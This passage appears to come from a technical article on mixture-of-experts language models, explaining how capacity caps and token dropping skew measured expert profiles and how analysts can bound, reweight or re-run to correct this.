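For expert A under order of arrival, m is 4, n is 8 and newlines have a share of 0.75. The bounds are 0.375 and 0.875, and the true share is 0.5. The width of the range is (n − m)/n, which is the share of its tokens that the expert lost, so collecting more text narrows the range only if the expert loses a smaller share. The bounds can still show which kind of token is in the majority. If the expert lost less than a third of its tokens, a kind that makes up 75 per cent of the processed set must also be a majority of the chosen set.

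A log of processed tokens doesn't contain n, but the analyst may find it elsewhere. Under top-1 routing, f_i in Fedus and colleagues' balancing loss is the fraction of tokens that chose expert i, so if a training log shows f_i = 0.5 for A and 16 tokens, n = 8. The total number of drops gives an upper limit on n. The layer dropped four assignments, so at most eight tokens chose A. The bounds widen as n grows, so those for n = 8 hold even if A lost fewer than four tokens.

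An analyst can narrow the bounds by comparing the text with the logs. Under top-1 routing, a token missing from every expert's log must have been dropped. Here the missing tokens are one newline and three equals signs. Expert A's newline share therefore lies between 3/7 (43 per cent), if A lost only the three equals signs, and 4/5 (80 per cent), if it lost only the newline.

### Weighting by the chance of admission

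If the layer admits tokens at random with known probabilities, the analyst can estimate the mix instead of only bounding it. The method comes from survey statistics, where Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952. Each sampled item counts as 1/π items, where π is the probability that the item entered the sample. For an expert, the estimated number of tokens of kind u in its chosen set is

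$$\hat n_u = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{processed},\ \text{kind } u} \frac{1}{\pi_t}$$

Each token of that kind in the chosen set adds 1/π_t with probability π_t and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is 1. The estimate is therefore right on average, as long as every π_t is above zero.

For example, take an expert with 64 places per group in a layer that fills places at random. In the first group, 160 tokens choose it, so each has a 0.4 chance of a place and a weight of 2.5. In the second, 40 tokens choose it and all get in. Suppose the draw in the first group happens to match the average:

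| | Newlines processed | Equals signs processed | Newlines, weighted | Equals signs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group (π = 0.4) | 16 | 48 | 40 | 120 |
| Second group (π = 1) | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 46 | 58 | 70 | 130 |

Newlines make up 44 per cent of the processed tokens but 35 per cent of the weighted total, which is their true share of the 200 tokens that chose the expert. The weighted share would vary between draws, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Weighting can't correct the shares within a single group, because every token there has the same weight.

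The method also corrects for GShard's random draw, as long as the expert has room. A token passes the draw with a probability of twice its normalised second gate value, which the combine tensor stores for every processed token. If an expert processed 80 second-choice tokens with a value of 0.4 and 20 with a value of 0.1, the weights are 1.25 and 5, and the estimate is 100 tokens of each kind before the draw.

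Weighting fails when a kind of token is never admitted. Under score order, expert A processes four equals signs and no newlines. No weight can raise the newline count from zero to four, so the analyst must use the bounds instead. Admitting tokens in order of arrival causes the same problem if the order is fixed, because a token after the cut-off is never admitted.

Shuffling the order of sequences within a group can correct the bias against late tokens in some layouts. If a group holds four similar sequences end to end and an expert fills up halfway through, shuffling them gives each token an equal chance of being processed. Shuffling has no effect if each group holds only one sequence, and the expert still drops the late tokens.

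### What a dropless re-run measures

An analyst with the model's weights could remove the cap, run the text again and log the router's choices. But removing the cap can change the routing in every mixture-of-experts layer after the first, so the logged choices come from a different forward pass than the capped one.

Recent evidence suggests that such changes spread easily. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one selected expert at each of two or three layers for the last token of a prompt. At least one later layer then chose a different set of experts in 91.5 per cent of cases on Qwen3.6 and 83.5 per cent on Gemma4. On average, 3.18 later layers changed on Qwen3.6 and 2.27 on Gemma4. These figures may overstate the disturbance to an expert's profile, because both models choose eight experts per layer and a layer counts as changed even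 if only one of the eight differs. The test also replaced an expert's output, whereas a capacity cap removes it.

Xu and colleagues also repeated the replacements with later layers forced to keep their original experts. On both models, the average effect on the score gap between two candidate answers remained above 90 per cent of its original size. But individual effects changed a lot. On Qwen3.6, the effect of the same replacement differed by 0.058 on average between the two versions, compared with an average effect of 0.108.

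*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) offers some evidence that a single missing expert may matter little. It compared removing one expert that the model had selected for a concept, such as religion or clock times, with removing a matched control expert. Across 64 prompts per concept, removing the selected expert did not reliably lower the probability of the concept's words more than removing the control did. However, the test measured predictions rather than later routing, and the model may have compensated for the missing expert.

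Any comparison of capped and dropless runs should use a fixed text. If the model writes its own text, the runs can diverge completely, because once they choose different words, their experts process different texts. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept the weights and the preceding text fixed and added noise to the routing. As the noise grew, the word the model had originally ranked first fell further in the ranking.

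An analyst can recover the capped model's choices by re-running it with the cap on, using the same groups, order and random seed, and logging the router's choices before the mask is applied. They can also find out what an expert would have computed for a dropped token by applying the expert to that token's stored vector outside the model, which does not affect the later layers.

### A sweep over capacities and policies

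Researchers could measure how much a cap changes experts' apparent specialities by running one trained model on one fixed text at several capacity factors, such as 1.0, 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0, and once without a cap. They would repeat each capped run under several dropping policies and keep the groups the same throughout.

The comparison needs a stated distance between profiles. Let P_u and Q_u be the shares of token kind u in two sets. A suitable measure is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no kind in common:

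$$D(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_u |P_u - Q_u|$$

It has a convenient property here. If an expert lost a share d of its chosen set, and L is the mix of the lost tokens, then

$$D(\text{chosen}, \text{processed}) = d \times D(L, \text{processed})$$

The first factor is how much the expert lost, and the second is how different the lost tokens were from those it kept. The distance can never exceed d. For expert A, the sweep would give these distances from the chosen set:

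| Capacity factor | Largest possible (d) | Order of arrival | Score order | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More capacity doesn't always bring a profile closer to the truth. Under order of arrival, the distance rises from 0.25 to 0.30 when A gets a fifth place, because the next token to arrive is another newline. The sweep needs the random column as a baseline because even a policy that ignores the kind of token produces some distance by chance. At a factor of 1.0, that distance is at least 0.25 in about half of all draws. Real data would have far more tokens per expert and so a much lower baseline.

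Jaccard similarity, the overlap of two sets divided by their union, is a poor choice for this comparison. For an expert's chosen and processed sets it equals m/n, which is 0.5 for A at a factor of 1.0 under every policy. It is more useful for comparing the tokens that chose an expert with and without a cap, because each set can contain tokens that the other lacks.

For layers after the first, an analyst should save three profiles per expert: the tokens it processed under the cap, the tokens that chose it under the cap, and the tokens that chose it in the dropless run. The distance between the first two profiles shows what the cap removed in that layer, and the distance between the last two shows how far caps in earlier layers changed the routing. Capping only one layer at a time would separate the effects further.

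### Has anyone run this comparison?

No published study seems to have measured and corrected this distortion. *Capacity-Aware Inference* comes closest. It tests one OLMoE checkpoint at three capacity factors under four policies and reports accuracy, loads and drop rates, but not which kinds of token each expert processed. Its code already computes the router's choices and the final assignments as separate masks, so adding those expert profiles would take little work.

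Other studies vary the capacity during training but measure only quality. Gale and colleagues trained separate models with capacity factors of 1, 1.5 and 2, and without token dropping. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on another language model, found no meaningful difference in quality between factors of 1.0 and 1.5 in short runs, and its developers chose dropless training. Models of equal quality may still divide the text among their experts differently.

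*CIPHER-MoE* compares experts by plotting the vectors that reach the router, coloured by expert. It reports clearer separation between experts in models trained with its capacity limit. But the training also added a loss that favours routing tokens to experts on nearby devices, so the limit may not be the cause. If the plots show only admitted tokens, the admission rule alone could tighten the clusters, because each expert keeps the tokens most similar to its row of the router matrix.

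Expert 9 in one model has no particular relation to expert 9 in another, so researchers comparing separately trained models would first have to match up the experts. They would also have to train several copies with different random seeds to learn how much profiles vary by seed alone. A sweep on one checkpoint avoids both steps, but it holds the weights fixed, so researchers still need separate training runs to find out how a cap during training shapes the experts.
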